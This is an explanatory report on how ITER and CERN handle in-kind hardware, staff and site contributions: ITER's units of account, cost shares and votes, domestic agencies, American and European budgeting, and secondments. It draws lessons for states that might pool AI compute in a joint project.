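# In-kind hardware contributions to ITER and CERN as models for states pooling AI compute

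## What in-kind contributions are and why they matter for sharing AI compute

An in-kind contribution is equipment, buildings, services or staff that a state supplies to a joint project instead of paying cash into the project's budget. Most large international science facilities use both kinds of contribution, in widely varying proportions. The European Southern Observatory runs almost entirely on cash, according to the OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), a study of how governments pay for such facilities. At the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany, in-kind contributions from more than 20 institutes made up about half of the construction and commissioning budget, according to European XFEL's *In-kind contributions*. At the fusion project ITER, the in-kind share is 80 to 90 percent.

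Building the most capable AI systems takes more computing hardware than most states can afford alone. States that wanted to build such a system together would have to decide what each would contribute. Several proposals for a joint AI project use ITER or the physics laboratory CERN as a model.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor being built in southern France by seven members: China, the European Union (formally through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community), India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets keep an extremely hot gas away from the walls so that light atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. The goal is to produce about 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating (Congressional Research Service, *ITER*, 2025). The machine will not generate electricity. Construction began in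 2010, and the schedule announced in July 2024 puts full operation in 2039.

The ITER Organization, an international body, is assembling the machine and will run it, but buys relatively little of it. According to the ITER Organization, the members agreed to supply about nine tenths of their contributions as completed components, systems or buildings, and the rest as cash for its operating budget. Europe covers a little under half of the construction cost, and the other six members split the rest equally. Each member works through a Domestic Agency, a legal entity with its own staff and budget that places contracts with industry.

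The vacuum vessel, the chamber in which the fusion reactions will take place, shows how this works. It consists of nine sectors. Europe's Domestic Agency, Fusion for Energy, completed the last of the European sectors with the manufacturers Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto and has delivered it to the site (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). The European Union funds Fusion for Energy, which pays the manufacturers, and the ITER Organization receives the finished sectors. By the end of July 2026, workers had installed six of the nine sector modules, almost six months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026).

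The nine-tenths figure is a plan for the whole of construction, and the split in a single year can be quite different. For 2023, the ITER Organization reported €541 million in cash contributions and €82 million in kind. The value the project records for a delivery may also be well below what the member spent on it. The American record is closer to the plan. Through fiscal year 2017, the United States had contributed $975 million in kind and $145 million in cash, according to the magazine Physics Today, so 87 percent of its contribution was in kind. It was also $65 million behind on its cash contributions, and paying that amount would have lowered the in-kind share to 82 percent.

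### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is half a century older than ITER and splits its costs differently. Twelve states signed its convention in 1953. It now has 25 Member States, and more than 600 institutes and universities use its facilities, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Its best-known machine is the Large Hadron Collider, which accelerates particles around a ring and collides them inside large detectors.

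CERN's accelerators and detectors have separate sources of funding, a division that Wells (2022), in *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations*, traces to the 1980s. CERN pays for accelerators from its own budget, which Member States fund, and from non-members' contributions to projects. A standard formula based on national income sets each Member State's dues. The institutes that want to use the detectors provide most of them in kind.

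Each experiment belongs to a Collaboration, the group of institutes that builds and runs it. ATLAS, one of the largest, has more than 3,000 members and a detector that is 44 meters long and weighs 7,000 tonnes. Groups of institutes each build a part of the apparatus, and a funding agency in each country pays for its institutes' share. The agencies also pay cash into a Common Fund, which buys items that no laboratory particularly wants to contribute, such as support frames and shared cooling. CERN, as host, provides the cavern, the electricity and the transport of components to the site.

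ITER and CERN, which advocates of an international AI project tend to mention together, obtain their central machines in nearly opposite ways. ITER's members supply the parts of the machine, while CERN's members pay for theirs with money and institutes then bring their own instruments to it. An AI project modeled on CERN would collect dues and buy its own main computing cluster. If members contributed chips instead, the project would be following ITER.

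### What counts as a contribution

The treaty behind ITER defines in-kind contributions fairly broadly. Article 8 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers components, equipment, materials and other goods and services "in accordance with the agreed technical specifications". It also covers seconded staff, people whom a member's institution employs and lends to the project. Because goods must meet the specifications, a magnet of the wrong dimensions does not fulfil a member's promise, however much it cost. The European Spallation Source (ESS), a neutron research facility in Sweden, also counts research and development work, according to its *In-Kind Best Practices*.

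Title is legal ownership of a piece of equipment, which is separate from possession. A machine may stand in one state, operate under the direction of a joint body, and belong to another party. Credit is the value entered in a member's account when the project accepts a milestone or delivery, regardless of what the member spent. Suppose the members agree to value a cooling system at 10 million. The state responsible for it receives 10 million in credit even if it spends 16 million, and must cover the other 6 million itself. It also receives 10 million in credit if it finds a cheaper supplier and spends only 8 million.

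AI compute means the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips and data centers that supply it.

### Why states prefer to pay in kind

The most obvious reason to contribute in kind is that the money is spent at home. The OECD points out that cash in a central budget tends to go to the host country, where local services and support staff are cheapest and easiest to find. In-kind contributions keep the host from being the main beneficiary of the other members' investment. Some members want a guaranteed return. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope project, guaranteed its large members that at least 70 percent of their investment would return to them as procurement. Before the United States joined ITER, a 2005 statute required any agreement to ensure that the American-made share of ITER's high-technology components was at least proportionate to the American financial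 contribution (US Code, 2014).

By December 2023, more than $900 million of American ITER money had gone to domestic industry and over $500 million to national laboratories, according to figures the American project office gave to the Congressional Research Service. US ITER's *Industry Impact* (2026), a fact sheet from the same office, counts more than 800 companies in 46 states. It is a promotional document, and the number of states is a large part of the promotion because it means nearly every senator represents a state with one of these companies.

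A second reason is that firms learn to make things they could not make before. The ITER Organization says the purpose of the whole scheme is to prepare each member's science and industry, by having them build the parts, for the prototype power reactor that should come after ITER. Amirikas and Ghosh, writing from FAIR, an accelerator project in Germany, make the same case for big science projects generally in *In-Kind Contributions*. These are statements of intent by people who run such projects, and neither source measures what the firms learned. But some of ITER's choices are hard to explain any other way. According to *Sharing the ITER pie*, an early explainer from the ITER Organization, six Domestic Agencies produce the superconducting conductor for one set of magnets and ship it to winding lines that two agencies have set up. Dividing the work like this makes more sense if most of the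 members wanted companies that knew how to do the job than if they wanted to save money.

Equipment is also easier to get through a parliament than cash, though almost all the evidence for this comes from the United States. In one budget round under the Obama administration, the Senate's bill ordered the country to leave ITER, but the compromise kept it in and reserved at least $125 million of that year's money for hardware, Physics Today reported. *Science Committee Seeks Renewed Commitment to Fusion Research* (Thomas, 2018) reports that Congress withheld the American cash contribution from fiscal year 2016 but continued to fund equipment. When Lamar Smith, the chairman of the House Science Committee, defended the project in 2018, he warned of delay to instruments "being built here in the United States", according to the ITER Organization's *US Congressional hearing*. Cash sent to France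 would probably be harder to defend in this way. Equipment funding could still fall short, however. The administration requested $75 million in kind for 2019, less than half of the $163 million that Smith said was due.

Finally, promising equipment can limit a state's exposure to other members' costs, but the state still bears the risk of overruns on its own components. The American statute also required that the United States bear no financial responsibility for cost overruns in components made in other member countries. Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* names another advantage, that the contribution does not depend on the value of each party's currency. A state that has promised a pump still has to deliver it even if the price doubles, but it manages the contract under which the overrun happens.

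### The price

The project gives up control over its own purchasing. It depends on many buyers, each with its own budget, contractors and politics, and it cannot fire any of them. Thomas reported that Bernard Bigot, then ITER's director-general, told Congress in 2018 that if one component failed to arrive on time and to specification "it will stop the whole project". The Congressional Research Service lists the division of components among several partners as one cause of ITER's delays, along with the difficulty of the engineering, management problems and the pandemic. Managers at the European Spallation Source told the OECD that an in-kind share of 35 percent was just about manageable, and ITER's is more than twice that. The dependence is also political. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia has kept its role in ITER despite European sanctions, and the OECD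 attributes its continued membership to a clause that forbids members to quit during construction. In December 2026 Alain Bécoulet, a deputy director-general of ITER, said that the project could not go ahead without Russia, which supplies components that no other country makes, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). He was speaking at a congress in St. Petersburg, where it would have been awkward to say otherwise, but a project that has assigned a unique part to one member has few alternatives.

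### Why the question arises for AI

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that frontier AI development increasingly requires a large compute budget. Training at that scale often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large, power-hungry data center, and the biggest clusters have grown since they wrote. Science ministries are poorly placed to keep up, since many of the funders that the OECD surveyed said they were reaching a ceiling on what they could spend on large facilities of any kind. Pooling is the obvious response. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI megaproject among the ways to steer compute, though they disagree among themselves about which of these are desirable.

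Compute is also the ingredient of AI that most resembles an ITER component. Chips are physical objects that a state can count, ship, lock up or switch off, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A government could therefore, in principle, contribute a thousand chips as it would contribute a magnet.

It is less clear whether a state would want to contribute compute in kind, because some of the usual motives for paying in kind apply less well to it. Sastry and colleagues note that a small number of companies dominate several key steps in making AI chips. Most states that contributed chips would therefore be buying them abroad, with little of the benefit to home industry that makes ITER hardware popular with legislators. A data center built at home would come closer to the ITER arrangement because it would bring construction jobs and a grid connection.

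The proposals that invoke CERN or ITER generally stop before the point where a member hands over its hardware. A working agreement would need answers to four questions:

- How do the members value a contribution? ITER fixes values in advance, in a unit of account of its own. For CERN experiments, Wells explains, the "core" value covers purchased components and outside labor but leaves out the institutes' own staff, so the true cost can be considerably higher.
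- Who delivers it? ITER's members have to act through their Domestic Agencies unless the project's council agrees otherwise. At CERN the work falls to institutes, with funding agencies behind them. For AI hardware the party holding the chips might well be a private company.
- Who owns it afterwards? The treaty text in the Official Journal of the European Union gives the ITER Organization the legal capacity to acquire, hold and dispose of property. That leaves open when a given component changes hands, and a state could also keep title to its machines and offer only their use.
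- What happens when it is late or wrong? Somebody has to decide whether a delivery meets its specification, and somebody has to pay while the other members wait for a replacement.

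## How ITER prices and divides contributions

ITER's members agreed on a value for every package of equipment before they signed the treaty. They set these values in ITER Units of Account (IUA), which cannot be exchanged like a currency. One IUA equals 1,000 US dollars at January 1989 values. Because the packages are large, the project usually counts in thousands of units (kIUA), and one kIUA equals 1 million of those dollars.

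### Why ITER has its own unit

Japan and Russia both make superconducting conductor for the same set of ITER magnets, but their wages, suppliers and contracting rules differ. If the project credited each country with the money it spent, the one with higher costs would appear to have contributed more for the same length of conductor. Converting both bills into one currency does not solve this. ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001) points out that exchange rates reflect relative costs only for goods with a worldwide market, and fusion magnets have no such market.

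The team priced each part of the machine by the work needed to make it rather than by the amount billed for it. It divided the machine into about 85 packages, each roughly the size of a plausible industrial contract, and asked companies and large laboratories in the participating countries to estimate what each package would take to make. To compare their answers, it deflated money figures to January 1989 using each country's own inflation and converted them at that month's exchange rates. Russia had no reliable price index, so the team applied American inflation to the Russian figures, a choice it called arbitrary. The team then settled on its own figures for materials, tooling and hours of labor, and multiplied them by standard prices.

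Welding was valued at 55 IUA per thousand hours, including the cost of the workshop. Ten thousand hours of welding was therefore worth 550 IUA, whether it was done in South Korea or Italy. The standard wages within these rates were about 20 percent above the European average and 20 percent below the Japanese one, so on wages alone Japan could expect to pay more than it was credited and Europe less. The team warned that a package's value, converted into a member's currency, should not be expected to match what that member would pay.

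The ITER Unit of Account (IUA) has an official exchange rate, which the project needs for cash contributions and for its accounts. The director-general revises the rate every year in line with European consumer prices. It was €1,975.41 per IUA in 2023 and €2,082.08 in 2024, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). The revision doesn't compensate a member whose steel has become more expensive, because the member still receives the same number of units for a component. Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) put the effect of pandemic shortages and the war in Ukraine on Europe's forecast costs at €224 million, in 2008 prices.

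### Cost shares and votes

In April 2006 the seven delegations negotiating the treaty valued construction at 3,577.7 kIUA. Hardware, including its assembly and testing, accounted for 3,020.7 kIUA, management and support for 477, and research during construction for 80. The hardware figure barely differed from the central team's 2001 estimate of 3,013 kIUA, which included spares and deferred equipment. The members were therefore committing themselves to prices that were five years old and based on a design that industry had not yet built.

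Euratom, the Host Party, took on five elevenths of the total, or 45.46 percent, and France pays about a fifth of that. Each of the other six members took on one eleventh, which is 9.09 percent or 325.245 kIUA. The members also agreed to supply up to 10 percent more in the same proportions if the director-general proposed it and the project's Council, in which all seven sit, approved it.

Operation has a separate value of 188 kIUA a year, and the shares differ from those for construction because the host carries less of the burden. The operating shares also apply to deactivation and decommissioning, since operation makes the machine radioactive. If the members dismantled the machine before it became radioactive, the construction shares would apply.

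| Member | Share of construction | Share of operation | Votes during construction | Votes during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 45.46% | 34% | 3 | 6 |
| Japan | 9.09% | 13% | 1 | 3 |
| United States | 9.09% | 13% | 1 | 3 |
| China, India, Russia and South Korea (each) | 9.09% | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 9 | 20 |

The votes come from the draft Council rules of 2006 and matter only when members fail to reach consensus on a question that does not require unanimity. During construction, a proposal needs six of the nine votes. Euratom can therefore pass a proposal with any three other members, but all six others must agree to pass one without it. During operation, a proposal needs 11 of the 20 votes, cast by at least four members. Euratom, Japan and the United States together have 12 votes but could not pass a proposal without a fourth member.

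Votes loosely follow cost shares. Euratom pays 45 percent of construction and has a third of the votes. Voting weights depend on agreed shares, not actual spending, so a member whose magnet costs three times its agreed value gains no influence from the extra spending.

### Dividing up the machine

The negotiators then had to translate the percentages into specific hardware for each member to supply. They reserved about 11 percent of the hardware value for the ITER Organization to buy with the members' cash, mainly work that depended on close integration of the design or on installation at the site. They assigned the rest to members, package by package. Some packages went to a single member. India took the factory-made parts (60 kIUA) of the cryostat, the vacuum container around the machine. The United States took the central solenoid magnet (39.6 kIUA), and Europe took the concrete and steel-frame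 buildings (392.3 kIUA), which made up roughly two fifths of its in-kind contribution.

Japan has the same cost share as India or Russia, but the negotiators gave it about twice as much hardware to make because Europe had agreed in 2005 to transfer some of its own procurement to Japan. Europe pays for this work through annual cash contributions, according to Fusion for Energy. By the end of 2024, Japan had earned 357.6 kIUA of in-kind credit, more than its entire share of construction.

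Several packages went to a crowd. The conductor for the toroidal-field magnets, the 18 coils that surround the chamber, has a value of 215 kIUA. The 2006 allocation divided it among six of the seven members:

- Japan: 25 percent, or 53.75 kIUA
- Europe, Russia and South Korea: 20 percent each, or 43 kIUA
- United States: 8 percent, or 17.2 kIUA
- China: 7 percent, or 15.05 kIUA

Each percentage point was worth 2.15 kIUA to the member that supplied it. The project needed six Procurement Arrangements for this one product, which were signed between November 2007 and June 2009 (Farineau, 2011, in *ITER Project*). By mid-2011 China, Japan and Russia had each set up a production line to enclose the cable in its metal jacket. Europe and the United States were starting theirs, and South Korea was negotiating with Japan.

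Some of this splitting had an industrial reason. The central team expected that no single supplier could make enough superconducting strand, and it wanted Russia in particular to expand production of niobium, one of the raw materials. Limited capacity explains why ITER needed several suppliers, but it explains less well why one member got 7 percent of the work and another 8. The team was open about its other motive, which was to let any party that wished contribute to all the technologies specific to fusion. It had considered sharing every package for this purpose "even if this splitting leads to an increase in cost".

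The cost of splitting varied. The team expected it to be small for the windings of the same magnets, because the schedule required two sets of tooling anyway. The blanket, which lines the inside of the chamber, seems to have been less suited to splitting. In 2006 six members each received between 10 and 30 percent of its first wall, the surface that faces the hot gas. The ITER Organization (2025) reported that by the end of 2024 Europe had 47.6 percent and Russia 39.7 percent, which left less than 13 percent for anyone else. South Korea's share of the shield blocks behind the wall had meanwhile risen from 10 percent to 49.8 percent. The negotiators had allowed such changes as long as the overall cost shares stayed the same. Presumably the members found that making a sixth of the wall was too little work to justify a separate production line.

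### What a package earns and what it costs

Suppose one American package of diagnostics, the instruments that measure what is happening inside the machine, has an agreed value of 4.45539 kIUA. The American share of construction is 325.245 kIUA, so the calculation is

4.45539 ÷ 325.245 = 0.0137

and the finished package discharges about 1.4 percent of what the United States owes. At the 2024 rate its value is about €9.3 million, and the credit stays the same whether American laboratories build it for €6 million or €30 million, with Congress covering any excess.

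Under the draft financial regulations of 2006, a member that gives up a package must pay the ITER Organization enough to buy the equipment, even if this is more than the package's agreed value. The member's credit is still limited to the agreed value.

A member can spend far more on its contributions than it receives in credit, as the American figures show. At the end of 2023 the United States had 103.7 kIUA of in-kind credit in the ITER Organization's accounts, worth about €205 million at that year's rate. By then, according to figures the American project office gave the Congressional Research Service, more than $1.4 billion had gone to American companies and national laboratories. Part of the difference is work in progress, which will earn credit later. For example, at the end of 2024 the United States had received only 5.5 percent of the credit for its diagnostics and 65.3 percent for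 the central solenoid. But unfinished work cannot explain most of the gap. The 2006 allocation gave the United States about 8 percent of the hardware, or some 240 kIUA, and credit for all of it would have been worth about €500 million in 2024.

Europe's figures are larger and harder to compare. The first estimate of its in-kind contribution was about €1.7 billion in 2008 prices, according to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017). By December 2015, overruns on in-kind work had passed €2 billion. Fusion for Energy now expects to spend €23.3 billion on ITER construction in 2025 prices, and had paid €12.0 billion of that by the end of 2025. Europe's original construction share, 1,626 kIUA, converts to about €3.4 billion at the 2024 rate.

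Both figures in that last comparison cover cash as well as hardware, but the forecast also includes the agency's own running costs, and the ITER Organization's cash needs have also grown. The ratio of nearly seven between the figures therefore does not measure overspending by European factories. The €12.0 billion in payments is also not comparable with Europe's in-kind credit, which stood at 656.9 kIUA, or about €1.4 billion, at the end of 2024, because the payments include cash that Europe passed on to the ITER Organization.

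No single figure shows what the members have spent on ITER as a whole. The ITER Organization enters components in its accounts at their agreed values, so the €8.55 billion of property, plant and equipment on its 2024 balance sheet is a poor measure of what the seven members have paid for it. The members record their actual spending in their own domestic accounts, in different currencies and under different rules about what to include.

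The ITER Organization once estimated the cost of construction at about €13 billion, based on Europe's expected costs and the assumption that all manufacturing took place in Europe. Dividing the current European forecast by Europe's 45.46 percent share would give about €51 billion. Neither figure measures actual spending in China or India, where the same parts may have cost much less to make.

### When the design changes

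Each component's fixed value was based on a fixed specification, but ITER's specifications kept changing. The 2006 rules provided for this by having the ITER Organization value the effect of each change in units of account. The changes had to balance out within each member's contribution over the course of construction, unless the Council agreed on other compensation. A member that expected a design change to raise its costs beyond a set threshold could ask the Council for a remedy, but had to prove the increase and show that it could not absorb it. If a change made a component cheaper, the director-general could propose reducing its value.

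Good and bad luck were evidently expected to even out, but they did not for Europe, which had taken on the buildings. When another member's equipment changed, the room around it often had to change too, and safety requirements rose after the Fukushima accident. The European Commission also identified an incentive problem. The ITER Organization was responsible for most of the changes, but the Domestic Agencies paid for them.

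In 2015 the Council adopted rules for a Reserve Fund that compensates Domestic Agencies for changes initiated by the ITER Organization. Members pay into it in cash, in proportion to their construction shares. If a change adds €10 million to the cost of an American component and the fund covers it, Europe in effect pays about €4.5 million and the United States about €0.9 million. The ITER Organization now has to find the money for its own changes, which gives it a reason to make fewer of them.

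The fund departs from the original scheme by paying for extra costs in euros rather than simply adjusting a member's credit. It covers only changes requested after March 5, 2015, and excludes mistakes by a member's own contractors. In 2025 it provided Fusion for Energy with €5.8 million in revenue, compared with the agency's operational expenses of €650 million. The agency still expects changes to cause delays and extra costs, and considers it impossible to eliminate them.

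### The case for and against fixed values

The unit of account is usually criticized for hiding costs, and it does make them hard to add up. Probably the more serious harm, which the Commission described, is that the people deciding whether to change a component could not see the cost of the change in their own budget. Similarly, a legislature can see that its country has earned a third of its credit, but not whether another member is making comparable parts for half the money.

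Fixed values also go out of date, and the errors are larger for some packages than for others. According to the European Commission, it was clear soon after the project started in 2007 that the 2001 estimates were inaccurate. A member holding the most undervalued packages would pay more than its intended share without receiving credit for the excess. The members would still share the burden as intended only if every package were undervalued by the same proportion.

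The main argument for fixed values is that members would otherwise have to agree on what each component really cost. Crediting actual spending would give the least efficient producer the most credit, so every member would want to inspect the others' contracts. Companies would have good reason to resist. Even in 2001, the central team kept its detailed evaluation of each package confidential. With a fixed value, six members can supply the same conductor without needing to know what the others paid for it. Members also have a reason to look for cheaper methods, because they keep the savings.

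Fixed values have not ended arguments about money. After Europe transferred procurement work to Japan, Japan asked for an additional €75 million, and the two settled the matter in January 2014. Europe was still paying in 2025, and its agency, Fusion for Energy, expected to pay the balance in 2026. The Reserve Fund also exists because members would not keep paying for other people's decisions.

Fixed values would keep their advantages even if members disclosed their actual costs. Members could still earn credit at agreed prices while reporting what they had spent to the Council, in confidence if necessary. A group of states pooling AI hardware could do the same from the start. Two members that supplied identical chips would receive identical credit, even if one had negotiated a discount, and the group would still know what its computing capacity had cost.

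## The national agencies, staff and sites that members provide

Article 8(4) of the ITER treaty, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, defines a Domestic Agency only as "an appropriate legal entity". Members can pay cash to the ITER Organization directly, but their equipment, buildings and staff must normally go through this entity. Governments were free to choose what kind of entity to use, and they chose different kinds. The ITER Organization therefore depends on seven bodies, each of which gets its powers, staff and money under a different legal system.

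### Three Domestic Agencies

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 27 March 2007* (2007) created a new body, Fusion for Energy, as a joint undertaking, a legal form that Euratom's founding treaty allows for projects of fundamental importance to Europe's nuclear industry. It has its own legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Its members are Euratom, the EU countries and any other states that have tied their fusion research to Europe's. Its seat is in Barcelona, although the reactor is in France. European leaders chose both locations at the same meeting in November 2003, giving the agency to Spain, which had offered a rival site for the reactor.

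Sharing one ITER membership among so many governments adds a layer of bargaining. Each government sends two representatives to Fusion for Energy's governing board. Under the statutes as they stood in January 2014, a 13-person executive committee also had to approve contract awards by at least nine votes. The EU's auditors and its anti-fraud office can inspect documents at contractors' and subcontractors' premises. The agency's other work includes Europe's side of a parallel fusion program with Japan, under which Europe supplied a supercomputer.

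The United States manages its contribution to ITER through an existing laboratory, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which a contractor runs for the Department of Energy. The project office there, US ITER, can draw on the laboratory's engineers and purchasing staff, and other national laboratories do some of the work. But the office has no income of its own, and the department budgets for the American contribution as a single construction project within its fusion research program.

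Japan also used an institution it already had. Its agency is part of the National Institutes for Quantum Science and Technology (QST), a state research body, and works from Naka, northeast of Tokyo. QST took over the role in 2016, when Japan moved fusion out of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency in a reorganization of nuclear research that had little to do with ITER. ITER Japan's *In-kind Procurement for Japan* reports that 90 percent of the country's Procurement Arrangements are in place, which means Japan has agreed to supply those packages but has not necessarily delivered them. The remaining agencies are in Beijing, Ahmedabad, Daejeon and Moscow, according to a list that US ITER keeps for companies looking for contracts.

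An existing laboratory can probably start work sooner, while a new body is easier to protect from other claims on its staff and budget. Europe created a new body partly because dozens of governments had to act as a single member. A country contributing chips on its own would not have this problem and could use a national computing center, much as the United States used Oak Ridge.

Fusion for Energy also has a limited term, since the Council of the European Union created it for 35 years from April 19, 2007. The ITER treaty, which entered into force on October 24, 2007, has an initial term of 35 years too, so both expire in 2042. The treaty reserves its last five years for deactivating the machine, unless France agrees to a shorter period. Deactivation would therefore begin in 2037, two years before the machine is due to reach full operation under the current schedule. ITER's Council can extend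 the treaty by up to ten years, but it must vote unanimously to do so at least six years before the treaty expires, by October 2036. If it does, Europe would have to extend its agency's term as well.

### American law and the yearly budget

The American contribution needs both an authorization law, which permits the government to take part and usually caps spending, and an appropriation law, which provides the money. Congress can authorize the contribution without funding it.

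Congress was wary of ITER from the beginning. According to the American Institute of Physics, the United States left the project in 1998, during the design phase, because of concerns about cost and management. It returned in 2003. Section 972 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed the energy secretary to negotiate an agreement, but only on terms set by Congress. Besides the conditions on American-made components and other members' overruns, the US Code required the agreement to define the American financial contribution clearly, guarantee access to all of ITER's data and let American researchers carry out an equitable share of the experiments.

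The same section barred spending on construction until 120 days after Congress received the agreement and a report giving a fixed dollar estimate of what the United States would pay. Another report had to explain how the department would fund ITER without cutting its other science programs. "Construction" included making components but not designing them, so the laboratories could continue design work in the meantime.

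American negotiators initialed the ITER agreement in May 2006, and the Department of Energy (2006) announced that it would send the text to Congress for the review. AIP reported that in September Sherwood Boehlert, the chairman of the House Science Committee, wrote to the energy secretary that he was satisfied the agreement met the terms. The statute required a waiting period but not a vote, and Congress let the agreement through without committing to pay for it.

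In December 2007, two months after the ITER treaty entered into force, the US Congress gave the project about $11 million for fiscal year 2008, though the administration had requested $160 million. Congress later refused to pay the cash contribution, starting with fiscal year 2016, and resumed cash payments in its 2020 budget.

In December 2020 Congress replaced the 2005 conditions with a plain authorization for the United States to participate in both the construction and the operation of ITER. It also set spending levels of $281 million a year for 2022 through 2025, according to the U.S. Code (2020). A 2022 law raised them considerably. The table compares the current levels, from the U.S. Code's *Fusion energy sciences program*, with the amounts in the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

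| Fiscal year | Authorized | Provided or requested | Share of authorized amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $415.0 million | $200.0 million provided | 48% |
| 2026 | $370.5 million | $170.7 million provided | 46% |
| 2027 | $411.1 million | $77.5 million requested | 19% |

Congress authorized funding through 2027 but provided less than half of the authorized amount in both 2025 and 2026. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), President Trump did not sign the 2026 appropriation until January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year.

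The figure for 2027 is a request, and Congress has often given ITER more or less than presidents asked for. The administration described ITER as over budget and proposed moving the savings to domestic fusion technologies. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* had already linked a cut to a reassessment of ITER's place in American fusion strategy.

Funding for the rest of the department's fusion program has grown, from $590 million in 2025 to $635 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $678 million. ITER took about 30 percent of the program's budget between 2020 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. Its share fell to 21 percent in 2026 and would fall to 10 percent under the 2027 request. The administration seems to have concluded that the money would do more good at home, and a government that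 had promised chips to a joint AI project could easily conclude the same about its chips.

### Europe's seven-year budget

The EU plans its spending in seven-year periods, so Fusion for Energy can plan much further ahead. An amendment of December 2013 set Euratom's contribution to the agency at €2.915 billion for 2014 through 2020, or about €416 million a year. For 2021 through 2027, the contribution is about €5.6 billion. France and the agency's other members also contribute. With this backing, the agency can sign a contract for a building that will take six years to finish and be reasonably sure that it will have the money in the last year.

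The commitment is not absolute, because the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union still adopt a budget every year. The long budget period also protects an agency better against shifts in legislators' support than against a bad cost estimate, because it is hard to adjust when costs jump. After Europe's estimate for ITER rose steeply, the EU was about €1.3 billion short for 2012 and 2013. Its institutions took until December 2011 to agree on how to fill the gap, partly with money from other areas of the budget.

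A member's treaty commitments depend on its domestic law and budget, and the other members can do little if either prevents it from delivering. The ITER treaty has no penalty for late payment and no provision for suspending the vote of a member in arrears. Disputes go to consultation and then mediation, and to arbitration only if both sides agree.

Any member except Euratom has been able to give notice of withdrawal since October 2017, when the treaty had been in force for ten years. The OECD has described the treaty as forbidding members to quit during construction, which is stricter than the text. Leaving is meant to be expensive, because a member that withdraws still owes its full contribution to construction. That debt might be hard to collect, since a parliament would again have to vote the money, this time for a project the country had abandoned.

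Domestic law can also block a delivery that a member has already paid for. Under Article 20(5) of the ITER Agreement, no member has to transfer equipment or technology in breach of its own export controls. This exemption was presumably easy to accept for a fusion experiment with peaceful aims. In an agreement to pool AI chips, a similar exemption could undo the main obligation, because the United States already restricts exports of the most advanced chips. A member could promise 10,000 chips, then change its export rules and ship none of them without breaching the agreement.

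### Staff

Members can also contribute people. Article 7 of the treaty allows the ITER Organization to hire its own staff and to accept staff seconded by members. Both groups work under the director-general's authority for terms of up to five years. Their responsibilities are "exclusively international in character", so they may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. Appointments depend on qualifications, but the distribution of posts should also reflect each member's contribution.

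Under the draft staff rules of 2006, a secondee would remain an employee of an institution that the Domestic Agency had designated. The agency and the ITER Organization would sign an agreement covering the person's duties, working conditions, discipline and length of stay. The home institution would keep paying the salary, and the ITER Organization would add a monthly allowance for living costs in France. The ITER Organization would own any invention that a secondee made at ITER, as it would with a direct employee's.

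The negotiators planned to value a secondee by what the ITER Organization paid its own staff in comparable positions, taking account of the organization's direct costs from the secondment. They did not want to credit members' actual salary costs, for the same reason that they did not credit actual spending on magnets. In the salary scale attached to the draft, a mid-level professional grade started at €69,307 a year before tax and cost-of-living adjustments, in January 2005 prices. If a Korean institute and an American laboratory each lent an engineer for a post at that grade, both countries would earn about the same credit, whatever the engineers earned at home.

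Secondees' independence is doubtful. The draft required the ITER Organization to send each secondee's yearly evaluation to the Domestic Agency, and the home employer would use it in setting the secondee's pay. This gave secondees a reason to do good work for ITER. But they would return to that employer within five years, and it might also be building components they had to assess. Secondees in that position would know which assessment their employer preferred, even without instructions from a government.

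Members kept some influence even over direct hiring. The draft limited direct employment to members' citizens nominated by the Domestic Agencies, unless the Council approved an exception. The director-general chose among the nominees.

The negotiators expected about half of the professional staff to be direct employees and the other half secondees, but the ITER Organization has relied overwhelmingly on direct employees. The main reasons are probably that the members' own agencies needed experienced fusion engineers at the same time, and that a laboratory that lends a good engineer has to manage without them for several years. The draft had also reserved some posts for direct employees where French regulations favored continuity. Staff numbers have not matched the members' shares of the cost either. Roughly two-thirds of the employees have been Europeans, while Europe pays 45 percent of construction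 costs.

The ITER Organization later began borrowing people in another way, as ITER Project Associates. They remain employees of their home institutions while they work on the project, usually for a limited period and on a particular task. The arrangement resembles secondment, but the organization can use it to bring in a specialist in, say, welding inspection or electrical installation without creating a permanent post. Associates are chosen for the skills the work requires rather than to fill a quota.

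CERN depends on visitors far more than ITER does. It employs about 2,700 people, while more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its facilities. Universities and institutes pay most of these visitors, who register with CERN and follow its safety rules. CERN gives no credit for their salaries and does not need to, because the visitors come for the data. ITER had to offer credit because it would spend decades under construction, with no experiments to attract visitors.

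### The host's site

Euratom, as Host Party, has obligations beyond its 45 percent share. Under the site support terms negotiators agreed in 2006, it must provide the land free of charge and bring water, electricity, sewage and drainage to the boundary. It must also provide temporary offices, a high-capacity network connection and an international school for staff members' children. Euratom may designate another body to do the work, and the draft support agreement named an agency of the French atomic energy commission.

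The host had to install and maintain a power supply of up to 500 megawatts for short pulses and 120 megawatts of continuous power, and a water supply able to remove an average of 450 megawatts of heat. It also had to transport the components that other members built, such as Japan's magnet coils, to the site from the port of Marseille or the nearby airport. This meant adapting roads and bridges for the largest loads.

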